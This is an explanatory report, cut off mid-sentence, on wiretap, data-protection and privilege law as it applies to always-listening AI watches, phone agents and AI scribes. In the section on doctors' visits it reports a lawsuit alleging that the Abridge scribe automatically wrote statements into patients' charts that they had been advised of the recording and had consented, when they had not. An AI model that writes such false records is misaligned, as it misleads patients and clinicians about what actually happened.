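In the United States, recording a conversation without consent can be a crime. The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 requires the consent of only one participant. *Accessibility Is Not an Excuse to Forgo Privacy* (2023), a law-journal post about an AI pendant that records everything, reports that thirty-five states had the same rule that year. California and the other all-party states require everyone's consent. No court appears to have ruled on a device that summarizes nearby speech and deletes the audio, so anyone assessing Apple's Siri Recap has to start from the statutes.

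### What the statutes forbid

The Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally "intercept" a conversation. The U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions* defines intercepting as "the aural or other acquisition of the contents" with a device. The contents include any information about the conversation's "substance, purport, or meaning". The act protects spoken words only if the speaker expected nobody to intercept them and the circumstances justified that expectation.

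The one-party exception appears in the U.S. Code's *§ 2511. Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). A private person may intercept a conversation if she is a party to it or if one of the parties has consented beforehand. She loses this protection if her purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). Offenders face up to five years in prison, and the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* adds that they risk fines of up to $250,000 and civil damages.

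The California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) punishes anyone who intentionally uses an "electronic amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants to keep it among those taking part, unless the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it.

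New Hampshire also requires consent from everyone in the conversation. Its statute, the New Hampshire General Court's *Wiretapping and Eavesdropping*, covers acquiring the contents of a conversation as well as recording them. It punishes outsiders more heavily than participants.

| | Federal law | California | New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Acquiring the contents with a device | Eavesdropping or recording with an amplifying or recording device | Acquiring or recording the contents with a device |
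| Whose consent | One party | All parties | All parties |
| Wearer takes part | Legal, unless for a crime or tort | Crime if the conversation is confidential | Misdemeanor |
| Wearer is an outsider | Crime if the speakers justifiably expected privacy | Crime if the conversation is confidential | Felony if the speakers reasonably expected privacy |

### Applying the statutes to a café

When Joseph Cox tested a watch for 404 Media, it summarised a conversation between a barista and another customer.

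Apple's best argument is that nothing the always-listening Apple Watch AI does counts as a recording, because the audio passes through sealed hardware, the software deletes it, and no human hears it. Phil Lauer, a Pennsylvania defence lawyer, thinks the technology is "very close to being legal" because nobody is listening to the feed. He added that a court could still treat capturing and interpreting speech as unlawful interception, according to MacDailyNews' *Always-listening Apple Watch AI could test eavesdropping laws* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

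The federal definition weakens that argument because it refers to acquisition and doesn't require a recording. It originally covered only "aural" acquisition, but Congress added the words "or other" in 1986. A summary of someone's holiday plans is plainly information about the substance of what she said. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived *Definition—"Intercept"* interprets the term narrowly, as acquiring a communication through a device while it takes place, but the watch does this.

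California's wording gives Apple more room to argue, because it covers only amplifying or recording devices. Weinstein (2026), in *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio*, notes that all-party laws usually cover eavesdropping as well as recording, so the lack of a saved file doesn't by itself make the watch legal. But a wearer could reasonably argue that a watch which turns speech into text neither amplifies nor records it. A prosecutor could reasonably answer that the watch has to hold the sound briefly to transcribe it, and that a written account of a conversation is also a record.

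New Hampshire's definition of "contents" is broader than the federal one because it includes the existence of a conversation, which Congress removed from the federal definition in 1986. Siri Recap begins by checking whether anybody nearby is talking, so on a literal reading of New Hampshire's definition, the watch acquires protected information before it transcribes anything. A court might well reject that reading.

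#### Whether the speakers expected privacy

The wearer's best defence is that the conversation takes place in a café, where people at the next table can hear it. California's definition of a confidential communication excludes conversations that the speakers may reasonably expect others to overhear. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which advises journalists, goes further and reads the law as excluding any conversation in a public place.

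California's recording statute excludes conversations at a "public gathering", which is narrower than a public place. Otherwise, whether a conversation is confidential depends on the circumstances. The Shouse Law Group, a criminal defence firm, gives "using a laptop in an intimate restaurant" to record two patrons as an example of the crime, though the example doesn't come from a ruling. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Two friends murmuring in a corner could meet this test more easily than a barista talking across the counter.

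The friends could add that a person within earshot doesn't necessarily take in what they say, and Cox's summaries contained details he had not consciously heard. But speakers generally bear the legal risk of being overheard, so the wearer would probably win a case about ordinary chat at the counter. Her position would be much weaker at home. Cox's watch also captured parts of his partner's phone call from another room, and a case like that would test the law better than the café because few people on the phone behind a wall expect a listener.

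This part of the law also weakens as the devices spread, because a court could decide that people can no longer reasonably expect that nobody's watch is listening.

#### Whether the wearer was a party

When the wearer herself chats with the barista, she is a party to the conversation. Dickinson Wright's *When the Microphone Lives on Your Face*, a law firm's article about smart glasses, explains that a party generally meets the federal standard. In California she would still need the barista's consent if the conversation was confidential.

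The one-party consent rule does not protect someone whose watch records a conversation she is merely sitting near. The rule requires the consent of one of the parties, and if the watch picks up a barista talking with another customer, neither of them has consented. Recording them is therefore illegal even in a one-party state, at least where they could justifiably expect privacy.

Consent can be implied, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions—Other Consensual Interceptions*, but it's hard to infer from people who know nothing about the device. Siri Recap gives them no signal. Live Rewind plays a chime, but only after the watch has captured their words. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, a case about a website, a court held that consent given after data collection had begun was not valid. Epstein Becker Green's *Frances Green and Megan Archibald Co-Author Article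 in New York Law Journal* quotes Green's version of the rule: "consent obtained after recording begins is no consent at all." If courts apply this rule to watches, the chime comes too late for valid consent.

The wearer could also argue that she didn't intend to intercept strangers' conversations, because Apple describes the feature as summarising her own. This is a decent defence the first time, but it gets weaker once she has read a few summaries of other people's conversations and left the feature on.

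#### Whether to blame the wearer or Apple

It is easier to bring a case against the wearer, since she switched the feature on and chose where to use it. Mark Blair, a Seattle lawyer, argues that she could face criminal charges even after the text has disappeared.

The U.S. Code's *§ 2512. Manufacture, distribution, possession, and advertising* bans making or selling a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception, and New Hampshire has a similar ban. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a watch that also tracks workouts and shows the time fits that description. Federal and New Hampshire law also punish anyone who "procures" another person to intercept a conversation, but this seems unlikely to cover a company that tells customers to consider the people around them.

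Plaintiffs have had more success with the theory that an AI company is an eavesdropper. The people suing Otter.ai, which makes software that transcribes meetings, argue that the company is a third party in those meetings (Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes, 2026, *AI Transcription Tools*). In August 2026 a federal judge, Eumi Lee, refused to dismiss the wiretapping claims (Dinzeo, 2026, *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*). The case is at an early stage, and the judge hasn't decided whether Otter broke the law.

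The plaintiffs also try to avoid the federal one-party rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, they allege that Otter intercepted speech for a tortious purpose, to train its own software on the participants' words, and that it left its account holders to obtain everyone's permission. Other courts have split over similar claims. One let *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, a case about an AI voice assistant used by a pizza chain, proceed, while another dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* because the Wiretap Act exempts some activity in the ordinary course of business.

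Apple is better placed than Otter to defend itself against a wiretapping suit. Jones Walker, a law firm, warns that a business may face such a suit in California if its chatbot supplier can use conversations for the supplier's own purposes. Apple says it can't read the data Siri Recap sends to its servers and deletes that data afterwards. If that's true, the design protects customers' data and also protects Apple in court, which leaves the wearer as the obvious defendant.

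#### Hearing aids and old messages

Accessibility is one of Apple's main justifications for Live Rewind, and both federal and Californian law exempt hearing aids. The federal exemption covers a device that corrects hearing "to not better than normal". People with normal hearing cannot replay the last 15 seconds, so the exemption may not cover a hard-of-hearing person who uses Live Rewind to catch a missed sentence.

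Wiretap law gives people who send messages less protection from phone agents. Under the Justice Department's interpretation, an agent that searches last year's messages does not intercept them, because their transmission has already ended. Even in New Hampshire, the state's highest court has held that people who send emails and instant messages implicitly consent to their being recorded, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *New Hampshire*.

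### Lawyers' warnings and New Hampshire's review

On September 11, 2026, two days after Apple announced the watches, Bloomberg quoted lawyers from all-party states who doubted that deleting the audio would keep wearers within the law. Subodh Chandra said the features raised "serious concerns" under the laws of California and other all-party states. Joe Simons, a defence lawyer in Boston, expected a "case of first impression" in Massachusetts, one that raises a question no court there has decided. Colin Zick of the law firm Foley Hoag advised people to treat the features as they would a wiretap and ask permission first.

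The lawyers gave these opinions before anyone outside Apple had tested the product, and lawyers tend to identify risks when asked about them. But they came from several states and agreed on the main point. Apple denied that the features record conversations and noted that people already take notes with phones and wearables.

At least one state has since taken up the question. Cox (2026) reported on December 7, in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features*, that New Hampshire's Department of Justice said its data privacy unit was "actively reviewing this matter" and had been in contact with Apple. The other replies do not support the plural in the headline. The Illinois attorney general's office encouraged affected consumers to file a complaint, and California's did not respond. New Hampshire has not accused anyone of wrongdoing, and a review can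 end without action. Its statute is nonetheless one of the least favourable to Apple, because it explicitly forbids acquisition.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any processing of information about an identifiable person, including transcribing and summarising, whether or not anyone made a recording. Processing requires one of six legal bases, three of which are plausible for a voice assistant: consent, a contract with the person concerned, and the "legitimate interests" of the company or somebody else, provided that the processing is necessary for those interests and the rights of the person concerned don't outweigh them.

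A company can rely on its contract with an owner as grounds for processing her speech to carry out her requests. The EDPB accepts this in its 2021 guidelines but generally rejects a contract as grounds for using recordings to improve the service. Recognising people by voiceprint requires explicit consent. If a company discovers that it has processed speech by accident, it should delete the data unless it has a valid basis for each use.

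A bystander has no contract with Apple and usually hasn't consented, which leaves legitimate interests as the legal basis for processing their speech. When the wearer talks with her doctor, Apple could argue that she has a real interest in remembering what the doctor said. That argument is much harder to make for two strangers talking at the next table, because she doesn't need a summary of their conversation to remember her own day.

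The GDPR also bans processing information about health, religion or sexual orientation unless a special exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of those exceptions. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban can cover a whole batch of data if a company collects sensitive and ordinary details together and can't separate them at the time of collection. A watch that listens all day can hardly avoid collecting the two together.

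#### The household exemption

The GDPR exempts individuals who process data for "purely personal or household" activities. Without this exemption, keeping an address book could make someone a data controller, with legal duties to everyone in it. The wearer can argue that the exemption covers summaries on her own phone because they are like a diary.

The best argument against the watch's owner comes from the case of František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public street. The EU Court of Justice held in 2014 that this wasn't purely a household activity. A watch in a café also monitors people outside its owner's home, but it moves with its owner and keeps no images, so the comparison isn't exact. No EU court appears to have ruled on summaries made by wearable devices.

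The exemption may protect the wearer, but the regulation's preamble states that its rules still apply to companies that provide the means for household processing. A European regulator could therefore pursue the maker over the device's design, whereas an American prosecutor would probably have to start with the wearer.

#### Access to the owner's device

The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law, requires a company to get a user's consent before storing information on their device or reading information already there. The company doesn't need consent when the storage or access is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. The EDPB applies this rule to voice assistants.

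This is a useful limit on phone agents, since reading every notification isn't strictly necessary to book a table. But the directive's device rule requires consent only from the device's user, so her sister has no say, even though the sister's messages are on the device too. The sister has to rely on the GDPR, which normally requires a company that obtains data about her from someone else to tell her, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A company whose agent reads messages from thousands of strangers would probably claim that exception.

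### Why Siri AI and Siri Recap are missing from the EU

Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reported in June 2026 that Siri AI would not reach EU iPhones or iPads at launch. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law rather than a privacy law. It argued that the act would force it to give rival AI assistants the same deep access to people's data, and that rivals' designs might carry risks that its own doesn't.

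The European Commission enforces the act, and has maintained in earlier disputes with Apple that companies can open up their systems and still protect privacy. The text of the act partly supports this position. It requires Apple to give competitors effective access to features that its own services use, but permits measures strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the integrity of the operating system. On that view, the law doesn't ban Siri AI, and Apple has chosen not to release it on these terms.

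Apple's account of its motive is supported by the fact that Siri AI runs on Macs in the EU. The GDPR applies to Macs as much as to iPhones, but the Commission has designated only the iPhone and iPad operating systems under this part of the Digital Markets Act. Apple's concern about rivals also has some basis, because the iPhone's restrictions appear to have stopped Meta's Muse from reading Signal messages there. But Apple gains commercially if only its own assistant has deep access, and Scientific American noted in June that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real-world use.

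Apple doesn't mention Siri Recap in its explanation, but that feature was also unavailable in the EU as of November 2026. It depends on an iPhone and the Siri app, so the lack of Siri AI on European iPhones may be enough to explain why. If Apple releases Siri Recap there, European regulators will have to decide how the GDPR applies to people nearby.

### Chinese rules on phone agents

In June, Siri AI was awaiting regulatory approval in China. Chinese phone agents are already subject to the country's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which resembles the GDPR in several ways. It limits collection to the minimum needed for a purpose, requires separate consent for sensitive information, and exempts people handling data for personal or family affairs. It doesn't mention accessibility permission.

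In 2025, Chinese industry groups drew up voluntary standards that deal with agents more directly. The standards call for double authorisation, meaning an agent needs permission from both the phone's owner and the app it operates. They also discourage the use of accessibility permission to let agents control other companies' apps.

Double authorisation would let a messaging service protect its users from agents on their friends' phones. The main objection is that it would also let every large app block competitors, and the companies that blocked ByteDance's Doubao assistant in December 2025 had commercial reasons to want that power. A rule covering only the accessibility permission would not have applied to Doubao, which operated apps through a different, system-level permission.

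### Proposals for reform

American legislators have started to take an interest. Weinstein wrote in September 2026 that California was considering a law specifically about wearable devices. Ilana Beller of the consumer group Public Citizen told Cox that she had raised Apple's features at a meeting of about 80 state lawmakers and staff.

The simplest reform would require a light or sound whenever a device processes other people's speech. This could also help wearers in California, where section 632 doesn't apply to an individual whom all parties know to be overhearing or recording. The main objection is that a signal tells people about the device without giving them a way to refuse. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says bystanders have little practical means to refuse. A barista, for example, can't leave the counter each time a watch chimes. A mandatory signal could also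 force wearers with memory loss to reveal their condition to everyone nearby. The law-journal post on the AI pendant is enthusiastic about accessible technology but, as its title indicates, doesn't accept accessibility as a reason to give up privacy.

Limits on secondary use would let a company process a bystander's words only to produce the owner's summary. Meta's policy currently allows it to use information about people without accounts, such as a mention in someone's post, to develop its AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Who Really Controls Your Digital Likeness in the Age of AI Wearables*. A ban on secondary use would remove much of the incentive to collect such data. Companies can object that they need recordings of real conversations to make speech recognition work for more accents, and better recognition would also mean fewer accidental recordings. They could meet much of that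 need by recording paid volunteers. Enforcement would be harder, because an outsider can't easily tell what data a company used to train its models.

Other proposals would place duties on makers as well as users. Tech Policy Press reports that Bee asks its customers to "respect others by not recording without their permission" but offers bystanders little recourse if customers ignore the request. Legislators could require such devices to discard conversations that the wearer takes no part in, and let bystanders sue a company that breaks the rule. Manufacturers would object that they shouldn't be responsible for what customers do with a general-purpose product, and that policing customers would mean looking at data that Apple, for one, has designed its system not to access. The second objection is a good argument against a duty to monitor wearers, but a rule about how the device works when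 sold wouldn't require Apple to read anyone's summaries.

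## Conversations protected by a professional duty

Someone can record a conversation legally and still breach a duty to keep it confidential. Lawyers and clinicians owe that duty to the people they serve, and employees usually owe it to their employer. Devices that listen or read messages make extra copies of what these people say, and courts can obtain some of those copies more easily than others.

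### The duty of confidence and the right to refuse

A duty of confidence forbids a person to disclose what she has learned in confidence, whether in or out of court. Evidentiary privilege is narrower and lets someone keep certain communications out of legal proceedings when a court could otherwise order their disclosure. A lawyer who gossips about a client breaches her duty even if nobody sues. A client who repeats his lawyer's advice to a friend breaches no duty, but he may lose the privilege because the advice is no longer confidential.

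The client decides whether to give up the privilege. "The lawyer can't stop the client if that's what they want to do," says Richard Rosensweig, a Boston lawyer quoted in Olson's *ABA opinion addresses client rules in engagement letters* (2026). He adds that giving it up can expose the lawyer's own thinking to the other side.

Patients have a similar privilege in most US states. Federal courts recognise one for psychotherapy but not for medicine in general, so a doctor with a strict duty of confidence may still have to testify.

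American courts also protect "work product", meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. This protection is harder to lose through sharing than privilege is. In most courts, a party loses it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making an opponent much more likely to get it.

### *Heppner* and the rulings on the other side

Judge Jed Rakoff's *United States v. Heppner* (2026) was the first American ruling on whether a person's exchanges with a chatbot are privileged. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, which he denied. Once he knew he was a target, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. His lawyers argued that the documents included information they had given him, and that he wrote the documents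 in order to talk to counsel and later shared them with counsel.

Rakoff rejected the claim at a hearing on February 10, 2026, and gave his reasons in writing a week later. He thought the fact that Claude isn't a lawyer was enough to decide the matter. He also found that Heppner couldn't have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. The last reason, which Rakoff considered a closer question, was that Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative. If the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, he wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, as an outside expert can.

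The passage most relevant to other devices is a footnote. Rakoff wrote that even if some of what Heppner typed was privileged, he gave up the privilege by typing it into Claude, as he would have by telling any other outsider. But the footnote answers an argument that Heppner's lawyers had raised only in passing, so it's a weak basis for a general rule.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the decision flawed and a threat to the legal help people can get from AI. They ask whether a defendant who uses an AI translator would also lose the privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff, arguing that a person converses with generative AI instead of merely using it as a tool. The privacy policy seems the weakest of his reasons, because email providers also reserve the right to give data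 to the authorities, yet courts don't usually treat emailing a lawyer as waiving privilege.

Other courts have disagreed with Rakoff, but only about work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in Michigan, Sohyon Warner represented herself, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand, according to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that he didn't decide whether attorney-client privilege applied.

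Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Texas judge followed *Warner* and another federal decision, *Morgan v. V2X*, and expressly rejected Rakoff's reasoning. The judge held that giving information to ChatGPT doesn't by itself make an opponent substantially more likely to obtain it. The courts may disagree partly because the types of case differ. The federal civil rules explicitly protect material a party prepares herself, while *Heppner* was a criminal case and Rakoff required a lawyer's involvement.

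### Why a watch raises a different question

None of these rulings concerns a device that overhears a conversation. Heppner typed his thoughts to a chatbot, and no lawyer had asked him to. If a client's watch summarises a meeting with his lawyer, most of Rakoff's reasons don't apply, because the underlying conversation is with a lawyer and its purpose is legal advice. The remaining question is whether the conversation stayed confidential, which depends on the product.

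Apple says it can't read the text that Siri Recap sends to its servers. An opponent has a much better argument for waiver if the company can read and reuse customers' transcripts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) says *Heppner* left several questions open, including the effect of a different privacy policy, the use of non-public tools, and a lawyer's own use of AI.

It may also matter whose watch it is. A client who knowingly wears the watch has chosen to create the summary. If a stranger's watch picks up the conversation through a wall, the client has a much better claim to keep his privilege, because modern evidence rules generally protect people who took reasonable care to avoid being overheard.

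### What bar associations advise

On December 22, 2025, the New York City Bar Association issued an opinion on AI tools that record, transcribe and summarise conversations with clients. According to Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6* (2025), the association concluded that lawyers must get the client's consent before using such a tool, although New York's recording law requires only one party's consent. Lawyers must also check the output for errors and consider where and for how long the supplier stores it, and whether the supplier uses it to train models. The opinion is advisory and doesn't bind courts.

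The association also concluded that an AI summary is materially different from note-taking, even if the software deletes the recording after transcribing it, because people speak differently when they know that a machine is capturing every word. Apple compares a Siri Recap summary to notes that the wearer might jot down afterwards. The association was writing about lawyers' own tools, before Apple announced the feature, but its reasoning counts against Apple's comparison.

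Some lawyers read the ethics rules less strictly. Haynes Boone's *Proler in Bloomberg Law on AI Notetaking* says an undisclosed recording isn't automatically unethical if it is legal and not deceitful.

Clients don't have to follow lawyers' professional rules. If a client brings his own AI tool, the New York City opinion gives the lawyer three imperfect options. She can ask him not to record, warn him about confidentiality and privilege, or add a term to their agreement that his AI's notes aren't a definitive record of what she said unless he promptly lets her review them. The last option is useful because AI transcripts can be wrong. In 2024 a federal court in South Carolina declined to consider automatic transcripts because they contained errors.

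The American Bar Association (ABA) went further in Formal Opinion 523, released on May 20, 2026, which permits lawyers to require clients to agree not to record their conversations. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1270* (2024) had already allowed this, provided that the agreement doesn't mislead clients about when the lawyer may stop representing them. Susan Cohen, a Boston lawyer whom Olson interviewed, doubts that most lawyers need such a clause, because in 30 years she has never worried that her clients were recording her. But her experience mostly predates watches that can listen all day and record a meeting without the client deciding to record it.

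A ban also has drawbacks. 2Civility's *When AI Notetakers Enter Your Client Meetings*, guidance from a commission on professionalism in Illinois, notes that transcripts can help clients who are deaf or who struggle with the language. It advises lawyers to ask clients to tell them in advance if they plan to use a notetaker, so that the lawyers can assess the tool before the meeting.

The ABA's 2024 guidance requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into an AI system that learns from its inputs. Zuva's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* quotes the guidance's warning that "boiler-plate provisions" in an engagement letter aren't sufficient. In Canada, National Magazine's *Using AI to summarize client meetings* recommends using tools that keep the data on the device, still with the client's consent. Plaud is one of its examples, but under Plaud's policy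 at the time, recordings might need to go to the company's servers for transcription, so lawyers can't rely on a product's reputation for local storage.

### Doctors' visits recorded by AI

Hospitals use similar software, known as AI scribes, to write up consultations. In 2024 the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente announced that its clinicians would use a scribe called Abridge. These clinicians include mental health providers, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). A scribe can let a doctor look at the patient instead of a keyboard, but someone has to ask the patient for permission first.

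In November 2025, Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, alleging that nobody asked him before Abridge recorded his July appointment at a Sharp clinic. He says he learned about the recording only when he read his medical notes. According to KPBS (2025), the lawsuit claims that Abridge automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when neither had happened. It also claims that the audio went to Abridge's servers, where employees could review it.

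According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, Saucedo wants damages, a correction to his records and a proper consent process. According to the suit, California law allows $5,000 per violation. ArcaMax reported that Sharp told reporters privacy was a top priority but that it couldn't comment on the case. Two other local providers, UC San Diego Health and Kaiser, require patients' consent, according to JAM'N 95.7's *A.I. In The Exam Room?* (2026).

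These are allegations, but the one about the charts is especially serious because a clinic would normally use the chart to prove that a patient agreed. If software writes the same sentence into every chart, that sentence can't show whether a patient agreed, even when the doctor did ask. If the audio still exists, it could settle the dispute, unless the doctor asked before the recording started.

In April 2026, patients filed a similar suit against two other Californian providers, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, over the same tool, TechTarget reported. They didn't sue Abridge. They argue that the violation occurs "at the moment of interception", according to Alston & Bird, a law firm. If a court agrees, a provider couldn't defend itself by showing that it deleted the audio soon afterwards.

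#### When the patient's device is listening

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that process patient data for them, generally including a company that supplies a hospital's AI scribe. HIPAA doesn't bind a patient who records her own appointment, or the maker of her watch when it processes the recording for her. The clinic must protect its own records of the visit but has no duty under HIPAA to protect her copy. HIPAA also didn't apply when the reporter's watch summarised his partner's therapy session, though the therapist would still have had a duty of confidence.

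Other laws fill part of the gap. The FTC can pursue a company that breaks its privacy promises, and Washington state has a law on health data held by companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. These laws mostly restrict companies, so they do little for a patient whose conversation with a clinic receptionist is summarised by another patient's watch. HIPAA requires the clinic to take reasonable precautions against people overhearing, but those precautions, such as speaking quietly, were designed for human listeners.

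### Restrictions at work

Companies have been restricting voice assistants for years. In 2012, IBM turned off Siri on iPhones that employees connected to its network because it worried that Apple might store what employees said to it. In March 2020, when lawyers began working from home, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya advised its staff to mute or switch off smart speakers during confidential calls. In 2023, Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices after employees put sensitive code into ChatGPT. Samsung said data on outside servers was hard to retrieve and delete.

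Governments are stricter. US rules, for example, generally ban personal phones and smartwatches from rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. *The Privacy Problem Built Into Voice Assistants*, an article on the security news site iHLS, reports that many secure workplaces restrict or ban voice assistants because an accidental recording could expose secrets.

Trade secret law gives ordinary companies a reason to set limits too, because in both the US and the EU it protects information only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. One employee's watch probably wouldn't end that protection, but a company that let everyone summarise product meetings on personal devices would find it harder to show that it had taken those steps.

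No general privilege covers trade secrets, so a judge can order a company to produce them, usually with limits on who may see them. Those limits have started to cover AI tools as well. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) describes a US court order that barred "open-loop" AI tools for all material the parties exchanged before trial, out of concern that such tools could expose the data permanently. The order applies only to that case, and Smith's account appears on the blog of Everlaw, which sells AI software to lawyers.

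Some lawyers also advise companies against using AI to take notes in meetings. According to ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say*, they fear losing privilege and dislike that the software keeps jokes and careless remarks, which an opponent could later obtain. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that Rakoff's reasoning applies to some business tools that let employees ask legal questions, and recommends that company lawyers supervise those tools.

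These rules are easier to enforce on some devices than on others. IBM could change a phone's settings before it joined the network, but a company can't change the settings on a visitor's watch or easily tell whether Siri Recap is on.

### A client meeting with two assistants

Suppose a man is suing his former employer for unfair dismissal. While wearing an Apple Watch with Siri Recap set to run all day, he tells his lawyer that he deleted some emails before he left the job. The lawyer's phone has an agent that reads her notifications, including texts from him and from a former colleague who may testify. The agent runs in its maker's cloud, where the maker can read the data.

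| Copy | Who could receive an order to produce it | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and full transcript in the client's devices | Nobody, if the devices delete them as Apple describes | Switching off Siri Recap before the meeting |
| Condensed text on Apple's servers | Apple, which says it keeps nothing | The same |
| Summary on the client's phone, watch and other synced devices | The client | The same |
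| Summary exported to another app | The client, and perhaps the app's maker | The same, or not exporting it |
| Original texts on the lawyer's phone | The lawyer or the client | None needed, since they have to exist |
| Texts and notes in the agent's cloud | The agent's maker, or the lawyer | Refusing the agent notification access |

The employer's lawyers would probably start with the client. If they demanded his notes about the dismissal, he would normally have to disclose that the summary existed but could claim privilege over its contents, as he could for handwritten notes of the meeting. They might reply that he lost the privilege by sharing the conversation with Apple. If Apple's description of its servers is accurate, he should have the better argument, though no court appears to have decided this question.

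The client's position would be much worse if he pasted the summary into a public chatbot to ask whether his lawyer's advice was sound. That would be close to what Heppner did, and Rakoff's footnote would apply directly. The client may also have another copy without realising it, in Apple's optional log of requests sent to its AI servers. The log includes requests from a watch, and the owner can export it as a file.

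If the client lost the argument over privilege, the summary could hurt him even if it was wrong. Apple warns that summaries may omit important details or get them wrong, and the summaries don't label speakers. A line about deleted emails might come from his confession or from the lawyer's hypothetical question. Correcting it could require one of them to testify about the meeting, which is what the privilege exists to prevent.

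Deleting the summary afterwards is risky because people involved in a lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant material. Even an automatic deletion after seven days could lead to an accusation that the client destroyed evidence. It is much better never to create the summary. The lawyer should ask about watches and phones at the start of each meeting, because a client who signed a no-recording clause months ago may have forgotten that his watch runs on a schedule.

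The lawyer is responsible for her own agent. An opponent could try to get the texts from the agent's maker, which has no privilege of its own and may not know that the texts are confidential. US law often stops communications companies from giving message contents to private litigants, but it's uncertain how far that covers the maker of an AI agent. Courts will sometimes order an AI company to produce what its users wrote. In January 2026, for example, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to publishers that were suing it.

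The client could argue that his texts are still privileged because he never agreed to let the agent read them, and that the agent was helping his lawyer, much as a paralegal would. *Heppner* didn't decide either point. The lawyer may have breached her duty of confidence even if no opponent ever asks for the texts, because she let a company read them without checking what it could do with them. A separate work phone with no agent on it would have avoided the problem. It would also have protected the former colleague, who isn't a client, so her texts to the lawyer don't have attorney-client privilege.

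## How well technical safeguards work

A separate work phone keeps an AI agent away from a client's texts, but most people carry one phone and rely on the protections its maker and apps provide. Each safeguard stops only certain readers at certain points. For instance, sealed servers can stop Apple's staff from reading a message without stopping the recipient's assistant from summarising it.

### Mute switches and on-device processing

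A switch that cuts off the microphone is the simplest safeguard and probably the most reliable. Amazon says the button on its Echo speakers electronically disconnects the microphones and turns on a red light. With the microphones disconnected, no sound can activate the assistant by mistake, which protects visitors as well as the owner.

A mute button that works only in software gives weaker protection than one that physically disconnects the microphone, because an app may still be able to read the sound. In *Are You Really Muted?* (2022), Yang, West and colleagues traced sound through popular videoconferencing apps and found that Cisco's Webex kept sampling the microphone while users were muted, and sent statistics about the sound to a server. Using such statistics, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish six background activities, such as cooking and typing, with about 82% accuracy.

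A muted speaker can't detect its wake word, so the owner loses the hands-free control she bought it for. That may be one reason only two of the 17 users Lau and colleagues interviewed used the mute button. Muting also doesn't protect people whose messages reach the phone as text.

On-device processing lets the assistant work without sending data to the company, which then has nothing to review, leak or hand to a court. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, consider AI features in messaging apps less worrying when they run entirely on the device. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg calls local processing the baseline for anyone who really wants AI in a private chat. Outsiders can partly check that data stays on the device by monitoring its network traffic.

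On-device processing does little to protect a bystander in a café, because the owner can still read whatever the device produces. Phones also can't run the largest models, so makers send harder requests to their servers. Apple says, for example, that an iPhone ranks notifications by priority on the device but sends picture descriptions to the cloud to generate the images. A product manager at Apple confirmed on the company's developer forum that no setting restricts a device to on-device AI features, although organisations can turn off individual features that use the cloud. The EFF has asked Apple for such a setting and points out that Samsung offers one.

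### How a phone checks Apple's servers

Confidential computing is meant to make the cloud nearly as private as the phone. A server normally has to decrypt data before processing it, which lets whoever runs the server read it. Sealed hardware, or a trusted execution environment, decrypts the data in a part of the chip that the server's operator can't look into. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it.

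Apple's Private Cloud Compute lacks that separation, because Apple designed the chips, writes the software, runs the servers and makes the phones that check them. Apple's answer is to let outsiders see the software. As its engineers described the system in 2024, a request goes through these steps:

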